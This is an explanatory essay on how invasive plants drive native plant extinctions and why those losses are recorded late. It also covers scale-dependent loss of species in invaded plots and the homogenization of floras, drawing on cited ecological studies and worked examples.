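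A population that can't replace itself may persist if newcomers keep arriving from elsewhere. *Ecological and genetic basis of metapopulation persistence of the Glanville fritillary butterfly* classified 4,415 patches of butterfly habitat and found 39% of them in networks that could not support the species in the long term. Butterflies from better parts of the landscape may still occupy those networks for a time. Likewise, an invaded region that has an extinction debt when considered alone could keep its native plants for as long as a healthy region nearby supplied seed. A forecast of global extinction therefore has to include every region where the species grows.

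A drop in reproduction may be the earliest sign that a species is headed for extinction. *Exposing the mechanism and timing of impact of nonindigenous species* simulated a native mud snail, *Cerithidea*, and an invading competitor, *Batillaria*, with starting numbers that guaranteed the native's extinction within 90 years. Most of the signs a biologist might look for took at least 25 years to appear, by which time the invader numbered more than 3,000 snails per square metre. A drop in egg production was the most reliable sign, appearing within 20 to 25 years in about 90% of the runs. The equivalent in plants would be a drop in seed output, although a species with long-lived adults can produce few seeds for decades and still recover if conditions improve.

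The forecast also implies that short-lived plants without long-lived seeds should disappear first, and that they should disappear sooner from small, isolated refuges and from places where the invasion is oldest. Butterflies and long-lived plants in the European grasslands fit the prediction that short-lived species go first, but the Alpine plants do not, because their extinction debts were unrelated to their ability to persist. The case for a large debt in invaded landscapes would be much weaker if botanists resurveyed landscapes invaded at different times and found no such order, or found new populations forming as fast as old ones died.

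Downey argues that land managers who wait for confirmed extinctions will be too late to save many species. That is a good reason to weed around a declining plant, which may cost little, but we can't estimate from it how many species are doomed. Successful weeding also removes evidence, because if conservation workers clear enough patches to cancel an extinction debt, the native plant survives and the record is the same as if there had never been a debt.

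## Why plant extinctions are recorded late

A plant extinction can enter the records late because the species takes a long time to die out, or because botanists take a long time to confirm that it is extinct. If a tree species takes 300 years to die out, a list that still counts it as living after 200 years is correct. But the Mauritian plant *Diospyros angulata* had probably been extinct for decades when the IUCN declared it so in 2025. Of these two delays, only slow recording could hide many extinctions that alien plants have already caused.

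### One palm at Curepipe

The palm *Hyophorbe amaricaulis* was once abundant in the mountain forests of northern Mauritius, where botanists recorded it in the eighteenth century. They later presumed it extinct. In 1942 R. E. Vaughan found a single tree in the botanic garden at Curepipe, and nobody has found another since. *The decline and conservation management of the threatened endemic palms* (Maunder, Page and colleagues, 2002) reports that the tree flowers and fruits regularly, but that every attempt to propagate it had failed.

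An adult palm needs only light, water and nutrients to survive, but to replace itself it also needs pollen, an animal or wind to carry the pollen, and a seedling that escapes rats and shade. The Curepipe tree's male flowers fall before its female flowers open, so it is unlikely to pollinate itself on its own. De Rocquigny (2024), in *SOS d'un palmier en détresse*, reports that the tree can no longer set seed naturally and that botanists in Brest, France, are trying to grow new plants from a flower stalk cut in 2023. Seedlings that earlier researchers raised from its embryos in the laboratory died after about three months.

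Other palms on the neighbouring islands are dying out in the same way. On Rodrigues, one variety of hurricane palm was common in 1879 and rare by 1949. Around 2000, Maunder and his co-workers knew of about ten trees, all extremely old. People often tethered goats around them, and the goats ate any seedlings.

A stand of trees that has stopped reproducing shrinks only as fast as its adults die. If 2% of them die each year, a stand of 500 still has about 66 trees after a century and nine after two, and is down to its last tree after roughly 310 years. Old age would probably kill the last trees sooner. An invasive shrub that shades out every seedling could therefore take centuries to cause an extinction.

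A species reduced to one plant can still survive. In 1979 a schoolboy on Rodrigues found the last café marron, a small shrub. By 2019 a nursery on the island had third-generation plants in flower, according to Botanic Gardens Conservation International's *The loneliest tree in the world* (2019). On Robinson Crusoe Island, *Dendroseris neriifolia* has one known wild tree left. Its seeds still germinate, and Kew has seven seedlings from a batch of 29, according to Live Science's *Scientists race to collect the last seeds from a critically endangered tree*.

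BGCI also lists about 500 critically endangered tree species that are down to a few individuals, all of which count as living. In Swiss Plant Science Web's *Alarming extinction rate in plants*, the botanist Jurriaan de Vos says that if a population of a thousand is reduced to one, "the thing is still not extinct".

Botanists disagree about the status of the Curepipe palm (*Hyophorbe amaricaulis*). Maunder and colleagues counted one surviving wild tree and listed the species as Critically Endangered. Kew's Plants of the World Online lists it as extinct in Mauritius, the only place it ever grew. Kew's botanists may regard the tree as cultivated because it stands in a garden. But BGCI thinks it probably sprouted there before the garden was laid out, which would make it wild. Its status could therefore depend on whether anyone planted it about 150 years ago.

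### Alive underground

Plants can also survive unseen in the soil. Downey and Richardson cite an orchid, *Epipactis albensis*, that may survive for 11 years with no part above ground, and a marsh sedge that may do so for 25. At the New Zealand site invaded by *Clematis vitalba*, some of the native plants that researchers could not find again after 26 years may therefore still have been in the soil.

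The seeds of some plants, especially in the pea family, stay alive for decades, and the longest-lived may survive more than 400 years. A species with living seeds in the soil is not extinct, even if its last growing plant died long ago.

Searching soil for the seeds of a lost plant is very unlikely to succeed. If 1,000 seeds of a lost herb remain in one hectare of soil, a botanist who takes 500 soil cores, each five centimetres across, samples only about one square metre. That area would contain a tenth of a seed on average, so the botanist would find nothing about nine times out of ten. Real seeds lie in clumps, which makes finding one even less likely. An empty sample is therefore very weak evidence that a species has died out.

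But few species can persist unseen this way for centuries. Downey and Richardson note that even persistent seed banks shrink quickly once plants stop adding to them. In South Africa, many native shrubs and herbs had fewer seeds in the soil where *Acacia saligna*, an Australian tree, had invaded. In the oldest *Acacia* stands, whole groups of native species had no living plants.

### Deciding that a plant has gone

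How long IUCN's assessors must search depends on the plant. A few wet springs might be enough for an annual herb, but for a shrub whose seeds germinate only after fire, assessors might have to wait for a fire.

IUCN's former flat 50-year rule was simpler, but it would have been wrong for many animals. In *The World's Rediscovered Species*, Scheffers, Yong and colleagues (2011) counted at least 351 amphibians, birds and mammals that were rediscovered over 122 years. They had been missing for 61 years on average, and one for 331. For most of them, the rediscovery was the first record since the original description. A long gap in the records doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was searching for the species in the meantime.

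Declaring an extinction too early can also do harm, because people may stop protecting a species that is still alive. Conservationists call this the Romeo error. IUCN therefore lets assessors tag a Critically Endangered species as "Possibly Extinct" when they think it has probably died out but have not confirmed it. Tagged species stay in a category for living species, so anyone who counts only the species listed as Extinct will miss them.

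Botanists have also mistaken living plants for extinct ones. They named one Ecuadorian forest herb *Gasteranthus extinctus* because they presumed it had died out. Pitman, White and colleagues found it alive at several sites (*Rediscovery of Gasteranthus extinctus*, 2022).

### Extinct, rediscovered and misnamed

The global count of extinct plants that Mongabay reported in 2019 comes from *Global dataset shows geography and life form predict modern plant extinction* (Humphreys, Govaerts and colleagues, 2019). Humphreys and colleagues built on nearly three decades of literature searches for seed plants reported extinct since 1753, when Carl Linnaeus published his catalogue of the world's plants. They still presumed 571 of these species extinct. Botanists had found another 431 alive and reclassified 232 as belonging to other species.

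In June 2016, the Red List had 130 extinct seed plants. This total and the total of 571 both include plants that survive only in cultivation, which make up 195 of the 571, according to Arnold Arboretum's *Gradations of extinction*.

| | Red List, June 2016 | Humphreys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seed plants extinct, or extinct in the wild | 130 | 571 |
| Share of all known seed plants | 0.04% | 0.2% |

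The Red List was much too short, and it also listed some plants as extinct that were not. Humphreys and colleagues checked all 130 entries and concluded that 50 needed revision. Ten of those plants survived in cultivation, so only their category was wrong. The other 40, almost a third of the list, had been found again, belonged to a living species, or should never have been classed as extinct.

Reports of extinction are more reliable for islands. About half of the 571 extinct species came from islands, but only 130 of the rediscovered species came from islands, compared with 404 from continental regions (some grew in both). A plant confined to one small island has fewer places where botanists could miss it. Of the species declared extinct, botanists have rediscovered 30 of 52 orchids but none of 23 species of *Psychotria*, relatives of coffee that mostly lived on islands.

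Trees and shrubs make up 80% of the extinct species but only 40% of all seed plants. Herbs may die out less often because they have larger populations and longer-lived seed banks. Botanists may instead have paid more attention to trees, in which case many extinct herbs are missing from the list. Humphreys and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The answer matters for invasions because herbs and ferns are among the plants that invaders displace first.

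Documented plant extinctions since the eighteenth century now number just under 1,000. *Native range estimates for red-listed vascular plants* started from the 52,372 land-living vascular plants on IUCN's Red List in April 2021, about 15% of the roughly 350,000 known species. By 2025 the share was still below 20%, according to *Protecting hidden treasures* (2025). IUCN cannot list a plant as extinct until somebody assesses it, so more than four fifths of plant species could not appear in its extinction total even if they had died out. Multiplying that total by five would not give a reliable estimate for all plants, because assessors often start with species that already seem to be at risk.

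### Species that died without a name

No list can include a species that died out before any botanist described it. Boehm and Cronk (2021) call such losses "dark extinction", by analogy with dark matter. *The diversity of ignorance and the ignorance of diversity* quotes them as saying that it is "almost certain to exist but remains theoretical". They were writing about St Helena in the South Atlantic, where sailors brought goats in the early sixteenth century but botanists made no thorough collections until the nineteenth. Any plant species that the goats wiped out in between left no specimen or name.

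The Mascarene Islands have a similar history. Colonists on Mauritius were cutting ebony in the coastal woods in the mid-seventeenth century and clearing land for sugar after 1709, before any formal botanical survey. An account of Rodrigues published in 1708 describes palms that are hard to match with any living species. Maunder and colleagues think some species may have been lost before botanists arrived, but early travellers' descriptions of palms may also be inaccurate.

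Botanists still take an average of 24 years to formally describe a new plant species after it is first collected. Species described after 1900 have gone extinct at almost twice the rate of those described earlier, probably because the plants that escaped notice longest tend to be rare and confined to small areas. Species that nobody has yet named are likely to be even more vulnerable.

Because of dark extinction, more plants have been lost than recorded, but nobody knows how many more. It does less to explain why so few extinctions involve competition. On St Helena and Mauritius, the unrecorded losses would mostly date from the time of goats, rats and tree felling, before most alien plants had spread. Competitors could have caused a larger share of the unrecorded losses of the past century, particularly among rare tropical herbs, but there is no direct evidence of that.

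### When the recorded cause is "weeds"

Even when assessors know that alien plants threaten a species, they often don't record which ones. Of the 482 Red List plants with alien plants among their threats in Downey and Richardson's 2015 search, 59% had only a generic entry such as "weeds". In the Australian state of New South Wales, officials had named no particular alien plant for almost half of the 419 threatened species affected by alien plants.

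A vague entry such as "weeds" makes the cause of an extinction very hard to establish afterwards, because nobody can check whether the weeds ever covered the native's whole range, though it does not hide the extinction itself. Natives also often face several invaders at once. In another study that Downey and Richardson cite, 43% of native plants threatened by invaders faced more than one, and some faced more than ten. The most sensitive natives may also disappear before anyone starts to study the invasion, so researchers measure its effect only on the species that survived.

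### What careful searching finds

New Zealand's flora is well surveyed, yet it has only three recorded plant extinctions. It should have many more if poor records were the main reason that so few plant extinctions are documented. In Australia, more searching shortened the list of supposedly extinct plants. Over about 20 years, botanists removed 89 of the 228 plants because somebody had found them and another 40 because of changes in classification, leaving 99 of the original entries.

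Missing records also can't easily explain why a much smaller share of plants than of vertebrates is known to be extinct. Biologists estimate that about 5% of bird and mammal species have gone extinct in modern times. If seed plants had suffered equally, about 16,700 species would be extinct, nearly 30 times the number that Humphreys and colleagues found. Poor surveying in the tropics must account for some of the difference, but botanists would have to have missed about 16,000 extinctions to account for all of it.

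The argument is weaker for tropical islands. Hawaii has long had professional botanists, and it has 79 extinctions in the 2019 dataset, more than anywhere else. Good surveys there find many losses, though mostly in places where pigs, goats and rats also did damage. On islands that lost much of their forest before the first botanist arrived, even good modern surveys cannot identify the species that disappeared unrecorded.

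A thorough survey also can't show whether the species it finds will survive. A botanist who finds ten old palms on a ridge has proved that the species is alive, so the flora looks intact even if no seedling has survived there for a century. Of the 431 rediscovered species, 382 are threatened with extinction, including 234 that are Critically Endangered. We would expect this if careful searching mostly moves species from "extinct" to "nearly extinct". But botanists presume a plant extinct only if it is already scarce, so the high proportion of threatened species among those rediscovered is not evidence that invaders made them rare.

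## Why invaded plots lose species while regions gain them

Botanists usually find fewer native plant species inside a dense stand of an invader than outside it. When they search a whole island, though, they usually find nearly all of its native plants, even if only a few old trees of some species remain. The same invasion can produce both results because the number of species people find depends on how much ground they search.

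Every naturalized plant species adds one to a region's total, even if it stays sparse, but only the few that form dense stands remove many natives from a plot. Suppose a region has 1,000 native and 200 naturalized species, and five of the naturalized ones form thickets on 5% of the land. Plots in the thickets may have lost half their natives, but the region still has 1,200 species as long as each native survives somewhere in the region.

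### The species–area curve

Ecologists describe how species accumulate as a survey covers more ground with the species–area curve:

*S* = *kA*^*z*

Here *S* is the number of species, *A* is the area, *k* is the number of species in one unit of area, and *z* sets how fast the number of species rises with area. Doubling the area adds about 11% to the number of species if *z* is 0.15 and about 19% if *z* is 0.25. On logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line with slope *z*, and its height at one unit of area (the intercept) is the logarithm of *k*.

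Suppose that an uninvaded wood follows *S* = 20*A*^0.15 and an invaded one follows *S* = 10*A*^0.25, with area in square metres.

| Area searched (m²) | Species, uninvaded | Species, invaded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 32 | 34 | 24 | 29% |
| 100 | 40 | 32 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 57 | none |

A botanist who counted species in single square metres would find half as many in the invaded wood as in the uninvaded one, while a botanist who searched 1,024 square metres of each would find equal numbers. The formulas are unreliable for much larger areas. At one hectare they would give the invaded wood 100 native species and the uninvaded one 80, which is implausible because an invader does not create native species.

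The invaded wood can have this steeper curve if the invader makes common plants scarce without eliminating them. For example, a herb scattered at random at three plants per square metre turns up in about 95% of one-square-metre plots. If an invader kills nine in ten of these plants, the herb turns up in only about 26% of the plots, but a site of 500 square metres still has about 150 plants.

The same death rate puts a rare herb in much more danger. If a site has only five plants and each has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is about 41%. An invader that killed the same share of every species would therefore eliminate many rare species from the site, so it matters whether real invaders harm common and rare plants equally.

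### Three invaded forests

Powell, Chase and Knight (2013), in *Invasive plants have scale-dependent effects on diversity by altering species-area relationships*, tested this explanation in three American forests. In Florida, cerulean flax lily, a mat-forming herb, was invading hardwood forest. In Missouri, Amur honeysuckle was spreading through oak and hickory woods. On the island of Hawaiʻi, the invader was the fire tree, which grows into the forest canopy and adds nitrogen to the soil.

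The researchers chose ten pairs of sites, with one site on each side of the edge of an advancing invasion. On the invaded side, the invader covered more than 90% of the ground and had been present for at least 30 years. At each site they counted species in nested plots of 1, 5, 25, 100 and 500 square metres, and individual plants in 50 separate one-metre plots.

In all ten pairs, the invaded curve started lower and rose more steeply. Invaded sites had far fewer species in the smallest plots but only a little fewer in the largest. Pooling the sites in each forest, which brought the area to 1,500 or 2,000 square metres, narrowed the gap further but did not close it. The worked example above therefore understates the species loss in the real forests.

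The curves were steeper mainly because invaded sites had 65 to 91% fewer plants, not counting the invader. Using simulations, Powell and her co-workers estimated that this drop alone would have steepened the curves even more than they observed. The observed increase was smaller because invaded sites had lost more species than a random loss of plants would explain.

Common species lost a larger proportion of their plants than rare species did, and this pattern was statistically significant at eight of the ten pairs. Some of it would probably appear without any invader, because two neighbouring patches of the same wood never have quite the same plants, and whichever species happens to be most abundant in one is likely to be less abundant in the other.

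Powell's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Invasive Plants on Biodiversity Across Spatial Scales* (2013), provides better evidence that invaders harm common plants more than rare ones. She followed 2,680 plants of seven native species for three years in the honeysuckle woods. Honeysuckle lowered the population growth of every species, mainly because fewer seedlings established and fewer plants grew large enough to flower. Under honeysuckle, the populations of most common species were shrinking, while those of most rare species were stable or increasing. Short-lived species suffered more than long-lived ones. Honeysuckle casts deep shade, and in a greenhouse the common species lost more growth in low light than the rare ones.

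Powell acknowledges that this finding is limited to species with enough plants on the invaded side to count. The rarest species, which are the most likely to die out, were not in the study.

Tiffany Knight, who co-wrote the forest study, said in the press release *Global plant diversity still hinges on local battles against invasives* (2013) that most natives "haven't gone extinct yet", so people can still restore invaded habitat and rebuild native populations.

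### When plot losses add up to regional ones

In *A synthesis of plant invasion effects*, Powell, Chase and Knight used a simple simulation to work out when an invader would eliminate native species from a whole region. They distributed 150 native species across a landscape of patches, with the most widespread species in up to 100 patches. An invader then took over 90% of the patches and eliminated about 40% of the native species in each of those.

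When most natives were fairly widespread, the region lost almost none of them, whichever species the invader harmed most. When many natives occupied only a few patches, the outcome depended on which species the invader harmed. The region still kept its natives if the invader mainly harmed common species, but lost some if it harmed all species equally. If it mainly harmed rare species, the region lost a larger share of its natives than a typical patch did.

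The researchers considered that last combination unlikely, but it may be fairly common on small islands, where many endemics are confined to one ridge or valley. The model also left out the passage of time and chance deaths in small populations. Both omissions make regional extinction look rarer than it would be over several centuries.

### What plot studies show together

The same three ecologists also did a meta-analysis of earlier plot studies. They found 76 studies and could use 57, which gave 125 comparisons between places with and without an invader. They measured the effect as the natural logarithm of the species count without the invader minus the natural logarithm of the count with it. Zero means no difference, and 0.69 means that the invaded plots had half as many species as the uninvaded plots.

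The effect shrank by about 0.20 for each tenfold increase in plot size. It shrinks by 0.23 in the worked example above, so those made-up curves are close to the average trend. On that trend, invaders that halved the number of species in one-square-metre plots would reduce it by about 9% in plots of 1,000 square metres.

But plot size explained only about a tenth of the variation. In the 99 of 125 comparisons that used plots of 25 square metres or less, results ranged from about 30% more species with the invader to about 95% fewer. Effects were larger where the invader covered more of the ground. An earlier analysis of 11 studies from Mediterranean-climate regions, cited by Powell, also found smaller losses in larger plots.

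A 2011 meta-analysis by Montserrat Vilà and colleagues also found that native plants are less abundant and less diverse in invaded plots. Individual studies have found much the same. *Giant invasive Heracleum persicum* reports that 47 of the 54 common native species covered less ground in plots invaded by Persian hogweed, a plant that can grow taller than a person, than in uninvaded plots. Yet the invaded plots had only two fewer native species on average, so a species count alone would have missed most of the damage.

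Losses can be much larger where an invader is dense. *Possible Impacts of the Invasive Plant Rubus niveus on the Native Vegetation* reports that in the Galápagos Islands, plots where this bramble covered more than 60% of the ground had 56% fewer species than the others. Introduced plants declined along with natives, so the bramble seems to suppress most plants beneath it.

*A plea for scale, and why it matters for invasive species management* notes that researchers have mostly measured the effects of invasion on diversity in areas of less than 100 square metres. Few have compared areas of different sizes within one study. Chase et al. (2018) found that 41 of 55 *Ecology Letters* papers comparing diversity between places or treatments used a single scale.

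### Plots chosen at random

Powell and her co-workers chose three invasive plants that dominate the ground and compared the most heavily invaded forest sites with sites that were barely invaded. In *No universal scale-dependent impacts of invasive species on native plant species richness*, Stohlgren and Rejmánek (2014) argued that such sites show a worst case and can't be used to generalize about plant invasions as a whole.

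Another study used two larger sets of American plots that surveyors had not chosen for being invaded. One had 706 randomly placed plots of 1,000 square metres in grassland, shrubland and forest. The other had 316 forest plots of 672 square metres, spaced evenly across eight states. In the first set, the species–area curve was slightly flatter where alien plants covered more ground. In the forest set, the curve started higher where alien cover was greater. Both results were the opposite of those in Powell's three-forest study. The only result that agreed with that study was that curves in the forest set were steeper where aliens made up a larger share of the plant cover.

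Stohlgren and Rejmánek's data are good evidence against the word "universally", which Powell's group had used to describe its results, but they are a poor test of what happens under a dominant invader. More than 70% of the plots had no alien plants, and fewer than 1% had more than 90% alien cover, so at most about ten of the 1,022 plots resembled Powell's invaded sites. Powell's group had limited its claim to invaders that become dominant. Stohlgren and Rejmánek also counted native and alien species together, so a plot that lost two natives and gained three aliens would look richer.

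Unlike Powell's design, the random plots show how little of the land is heavily invaded. If thickets cover 1% of a forest and halve the number of native species in each small plot within them, the average over all small plots in the forest falls by only half a percent. Stohlgren and Rejmánek add that some dense invasions later shrink or collapse.

### The British survey

Ecologists have had a similar dispute about Britain. In 2015 Thomas and Palmer analysed plots from a national survey of the countryside and reported that alien plants had not reduced native diversity. Critics objected that this kind of survey records widespread plants well but misses the rare ones, which are most at risk of extinction. Thomas and Palmer replied that alien plants cover too little of Britain to harm native diversity at a national scale.

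A survey of this kind could miss most extinctions of rare plants. Suppose a plant species grows on 100 hectares in a country of 20 million hectares, and surveyors examine 10,000 small plots placed at random. The expected number of plots containing the species would be 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance that the surveyors never record it. If 100 such species died out, the survey would have recorded only about five of them beforehand.

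The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A plant that covers a tiny fraction of the country can't change the average plot much, and finding no sign of harm in thousands of plots is good evidence that invaders are not generally impoverishing British vegetation. But a rare native may grow only in the few places where an invader is dense. Its loss would barely change the national average, and conservation workers would have to visit its known sites to detect it.

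Surveys often find that places with many native species also have many alien ones. *Location‐scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues combined 101 observational studies and found a positive correlation between the two on average, which was stronger where the sampled plots were larger. Ecologists had expected a negative relationship in small plots, where a rich native community would leave less room for newcomers. *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* (Guo 2022) concludes from two decades of further data that there is no consistent relationship in small plots.

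These correlations are weak evidence that aliens are harmless. As on islands, the same conditions suit native and alien species, and a place rich in both might have had even more natives without the aliens.

### Confusing cause and effect

Comparing an invaded plot with an uninvaded one measures the invader's effect only if the two were alike before the invasion, and often they were not. If an earlier disturbance killed natives and the invader merely benefited, a researcher would wrongly attribute those losses to the invader by comparing the plots.

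Comparing invaded and uninvaded plots can also hide losses. Suppose a moist hollow has 20 native species and the dry slope above it has 12. An invader that needs moisture fills the hollow and eliminates eight of them. Both places now have 12 native species, so the comparison shows no effect.

Most of the plot evidence is open to these errors. Of the 125 comparisons in the 2011 meta-analysis, only 15 came from experiments in which researchers added or removed an invader, and six compared the same place before and after an invasion. The other 104 compared different places. Random sampling does not solve the problem, because alien cover and species numbers can both depend on soil, rainfall, grazing and fire. Researchers would have to separate these influences statistically.

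Powell's group compared sites on either side of an advancing invasion, which reduced the risk that the invaded and uninvaded sites had already differed before the invader arrived. They matched the soil, slope and main native trees of each pair of sites, and chose uninvaded sites where a few young invaders were already growing, which showed that the invader could live there. The invasion might still have started on the side that people or storms had disturbed more.

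The condition of a site before invasion can also matter more than the invader. *What determines positive, neutral, and negative impacts of Solidago canadensis invasion* (Dong, Yu and He, 2015) compared 291 pairs of plots with and without Canada goldenrod. The plot with goldenrod had fewer native species in some pairs, more in others and the same number in the rest. The researchers attributed about 71% of the explained variation to the plant community goldenrod had invaded, 21% to goldenrod itself and 7% to climate.

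Tracking the same plots over time avoids most of these difficulties. Valone and Weyers (2019), in *Invasion intensity influences scale-dependent effects of an exotic species*, did this at a site where researchers had removed seed-eating rodents from some plots and left them in others. The large-seeded alien annual *Erodium cicutarium* came to dominate all the plots but grew most densely in those without rodents.

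In the plots with rodents, the invasion reduced the number of native plants but did not change the number of species across the site. In the plots without rodents, the number of species across the site fell significantly. Rodents also eat native seeds, so removing them may have changed the native plants in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that losses in small plots can spread to a whole site once an invader is dense enough, and that rare species then decline along with common ones.

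## How floras grow more alike while species counts rise

A region can gain species while its invaded plots lose them, and it can also become more like other regions. Shipping and the nursery trade have spread many of the same pasture grasses, weeds and garden plants around the world. Ecologists call this growing similarity between the species of different places biotic homogenization. According to *Biotic homogenization* (Olden 2006), the British ecologist Charles Elton predicted in 1958 that world trade would blur the boundaries between the world's great animal regions.

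The simplest way to measure similarity is the Jaccard index, which is the number of species that two places share divided by the number that live in either. If *a* species live in both places, *b* only in the first and *c* only in the second, then

*J* = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The index runs from 0, when two places have no species in common, to 1, when their lists are identical.

Suppose two islands each have 100 endemic plant species, the same 100 alien species naturalize on both, and each island then loses ten endemics. The last row of the table shows what would happen if all the endemics eventually died out.

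| Stage | Species on each island | Species on both islands | Species on either island | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before people arrive | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| After 100 naturalizations | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |
| After each loses 10 endemics | 190 | 100 | 280 | 0.36 |
| After each loses all its endemics | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Similarity rises from 0 to 0.33 without any extinctions, so an increase in similarity is not in itself evidence that native plants are dying out. In the third row, each island has nearly twice as many species as it started with, but the world has 20 fewer, because the newcomers already grew elsewhere and don't add to the world total. In the last row, each island has as many species as it had at the start, and the world has lost 200.

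### Europe since 1500

Winter, Schweiger and colleagues (2009), in *Plant extinctions and introductions lead to phylogenetic and taxonomic homogenization*, compared the floras of 23 countries and regions on the European mainland. They left out islands, where extinction and invasion rates are much higher. They reconstructed each flora in 1500 by taking the current list of natives, adding the extinct ones and leaving out plants introduced since then. Because the dates of European plant extinctions are incompletely known, they assumed that all of them happened after 1500.

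The average region went from 2,194 species to 2,664, an increase of 21%. The average difference between two regions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), fell by a small but statistically clear amount, from 0.543 to 0.516. A typical pair of regions used to share about 46% of its species and now shares about 48%.

Extinctions made European floras slightly less alike. Of the 537 species that had died out in at least one region, 468 still grew in another, and when a plant that two regions share disappears from one of them, their floras have less in common. Alien plants made the floras more alike, and their effect was about seven times as large. Many of these aliens were European plants, with 1,726 species native to one region and alien in another. Winter and colleagues knew of no native plant in Europe that competition from an alien plant had driven extinct, so the convergence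 of European floras did not depend on competitive exclusion.

### The world's floras

Two studies from 2021 extended the question to the whole world. Yang, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *The global loss of floristic uniqueness*, matched lists of native and naturalized flowering plants for 658 regions covering about two thirds of the world's ice-free land. They compared every pair of regions twice, first by their native species alone and then with the naturalized species added. They did not measure the effect of extinctions, because a region has usually lost entirely about a tenth as many species as have naturalized there.

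The main measure was the Simpson index, which divides the number of shared species by the number in the smaller flora. It works well for comparing floras of very different sizes. If an island has 100 plants, all of which also grow in a country with 2,000, the Simpson index is 1 and the Jaccard index only 0.05.

Naturalized plants made the two floras more alike in 90.7% of the 216,153 pairs of regions. The median increase in similarity was 206%, roughly a tripling. The increase is large because most pairs shared very few species to begin with. Two regions with 1,700 native species each, 17 of them shared, have a similarity of 0.01. If the same 36 plants from elsewhere naturalize in both, the similarity triples to about 0.03, although 97% of each flora is still absent from the other. European regions already shared nearly half their species, so on a comparable measure their similarity rose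 by only about 6%.

Floras also become less alike with distance more slowly than they used to. Among native plants, the similarity between two regions halves with every 1,791 kilometres between them, but when naturalized plants are included it halves every 2,683 kilometres. Floras converged most between distant regions with similar climates, and more between regions that belong to the same country or once belonged to the same empire. The British Empire alone had a network of 126 botanic gardens that exchanged plants.

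The floras that lost the most distinctness include those of New Zealand, parts of Australia and many oceanic islands. New Zealand has very few recorded plant extinctions, so nearly all of its convergence with other regions must come from added species. Islands also rank high because they are small and have many naturalized species and few native ones, many of which are endemic. After accounting for these traits, Yang and colleagues found that islands had converged with other regions less than mainland regions had.

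Floras can also be compared by evolutionary history, meaning how much of the plant family tree they share. By that measure, similarity rose in 77.2% of pairs, but the median increase was only 5.3%. Distant regions often have different species from the same genera and families, so their floras were already fairly similar by this measure.

In *Widespread homogenization of plant communities in the Anthropocene*, Daru, Davies and colleagues (2021) used a baseline of 1492, when voyages between the hemispheres began to spread plants much faster. They modelled the ranges of about 205,000 native species and compared squares of land 100 kilometres wide within the same country or province. In most regions, the average square gained species while the squares became more alike.

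Daru and colleagues included 10,138 naturalized species and 1,065 recently extinct ones. The extinct species number nearly twice the 571 seed plants that Humphreys and colleagues still presumed extinct, so if anything, the study probably gave extinctions too much weight. Naturalized species were still the main cause of the convergence, even when the researchers removed the most widespread invaders from the calculation or assumed that every threatened plant would die out.

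Daru and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their result may exaggerate the role of newcomers, because naturalizations are better recorded than local losses. The species' ranges are also model estimates, so the result is less direct than a comparison of species lists.

### When introductions make places less alike

Introduced species can also make places less alike, which ecologists call biotic differentiation. A plant native to one region that naturalizes in another always makes the two more similar. A plant native to neither makes them more similar if it naturalizes in both and less similar if it naturalizes in only one. A group of such plants raises the Jaccard index if the share that reaches both regions is larger than the existing index, and lowers it if the share is smaller.

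Suppose two neighbouring counties have 500 species between them and share 300, so the index is 0.60. Two distant islands also have 500 species between them but share only 10, so their index is 0.02. In each pair, 100 species from elsewhere then naturalize, 40 of them in both places. The counties become less alike, as their index falls to 340/600, or 0.57, while the islands become more alike, as theirs rises to 50/600, or 0.08.

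Olden reports that average similarity between the freshwater fish of six large natural provinces in California had risen by 20.3 percentage points since before European settlement, while average similarity between those of 43 smaller watersheds had fallen by 10.7 points. Olden attributes the contrast partly to the scale of comparison and partly to differences in where the introduced fish came from.

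In the global plant data, Yang and colleagues found that species native to neither region of a pair made the two floras more similar in 71.0% of pairs and less similar in 20.5%. Widely naturalized plants caused most of the increase in similarity, while those naturalized in only a few regions tended to make floras less alike. A species that has just escaped from gardens in one country therefore makes that country's flora more distinctive until it spreads to other countries.

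### Two syntheses without a general trend

Blowes, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization*, looked for convergence in 525 sets of records covering many kinds of organism. In 461 of these, biologists had surveyed the same sites at least twice, over 10 to 91 years. The other 64 were species lists for whole islands, countries or grid squares, spanning 13 to more than 500 years.

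They measured variety between places by dividing the number of species in a whole region by the average number at its sites. In the island example, this ratio is 2 (200/100) before people arrive, 1.5 after the naturalizations, and about 1.47 after the first losses. A falling ratio means the average species occupies a larger share of the sites.

The most common result was no change, but the ratio fell by an average of 0.3% a year. The species lists accounted for much of that trend. When Blowes and colleagues dropped every set of records with only two dates, which included all the lists, the ratio rose slightly, though not distinguishably from zero. Where places converged, widespread species had usually spread to more sites. Species counts rose by about 0.4% a year at individual sites and only 0.06% across whole regions, so the loss of rare species was not the main cause.

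Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), in *The global human impact on biodiversity*, compared sites under human pressure with undisturbed or less disturbed reference sites instead of following sites through time. They drew 3,667 comparisons from 2,133 publications, covering organisms from microbes to mammals. Invasive species were one of five pressures, along with land-use change, resource exploitation, pollution and climate change. On average, the affected sites were about 6% less similar to one another than the reference sites were (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 11%), and they had about 17% fewer species.

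Chance may explain part of this. Suppose two ponds have the same 20 species, and pollution eliminates ten at random from each. On average, five species survive in both ponds and 15 survive in at least one, so the Jaccard index falls from 1 to about 0.33. Keck and colleagues found the clearest differentiation under pollution and resource exploitation, which can quickly kill a large share of the organisms at a site.

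These results are compatible with those for the world's floras, because the studies compared places at very different distances. Keck and colleagues found that human pressures tended to make communities more alike in large-scale studies and less alike in small-scale ones. Blowes and colleagues found convergence mainly in the lists that covered large areas and long periods, much like the data Winter and Yang used. Nearby sites already share many species, so a newcomer that reaches only some of them is likely to make them differ more. Short surveys are also less likely to detect a gradual change. The more detailed time series that Blowes and colleagues analysed had a median length of 16 years, over which a change of 0.3% a year would add up to only about 5%.

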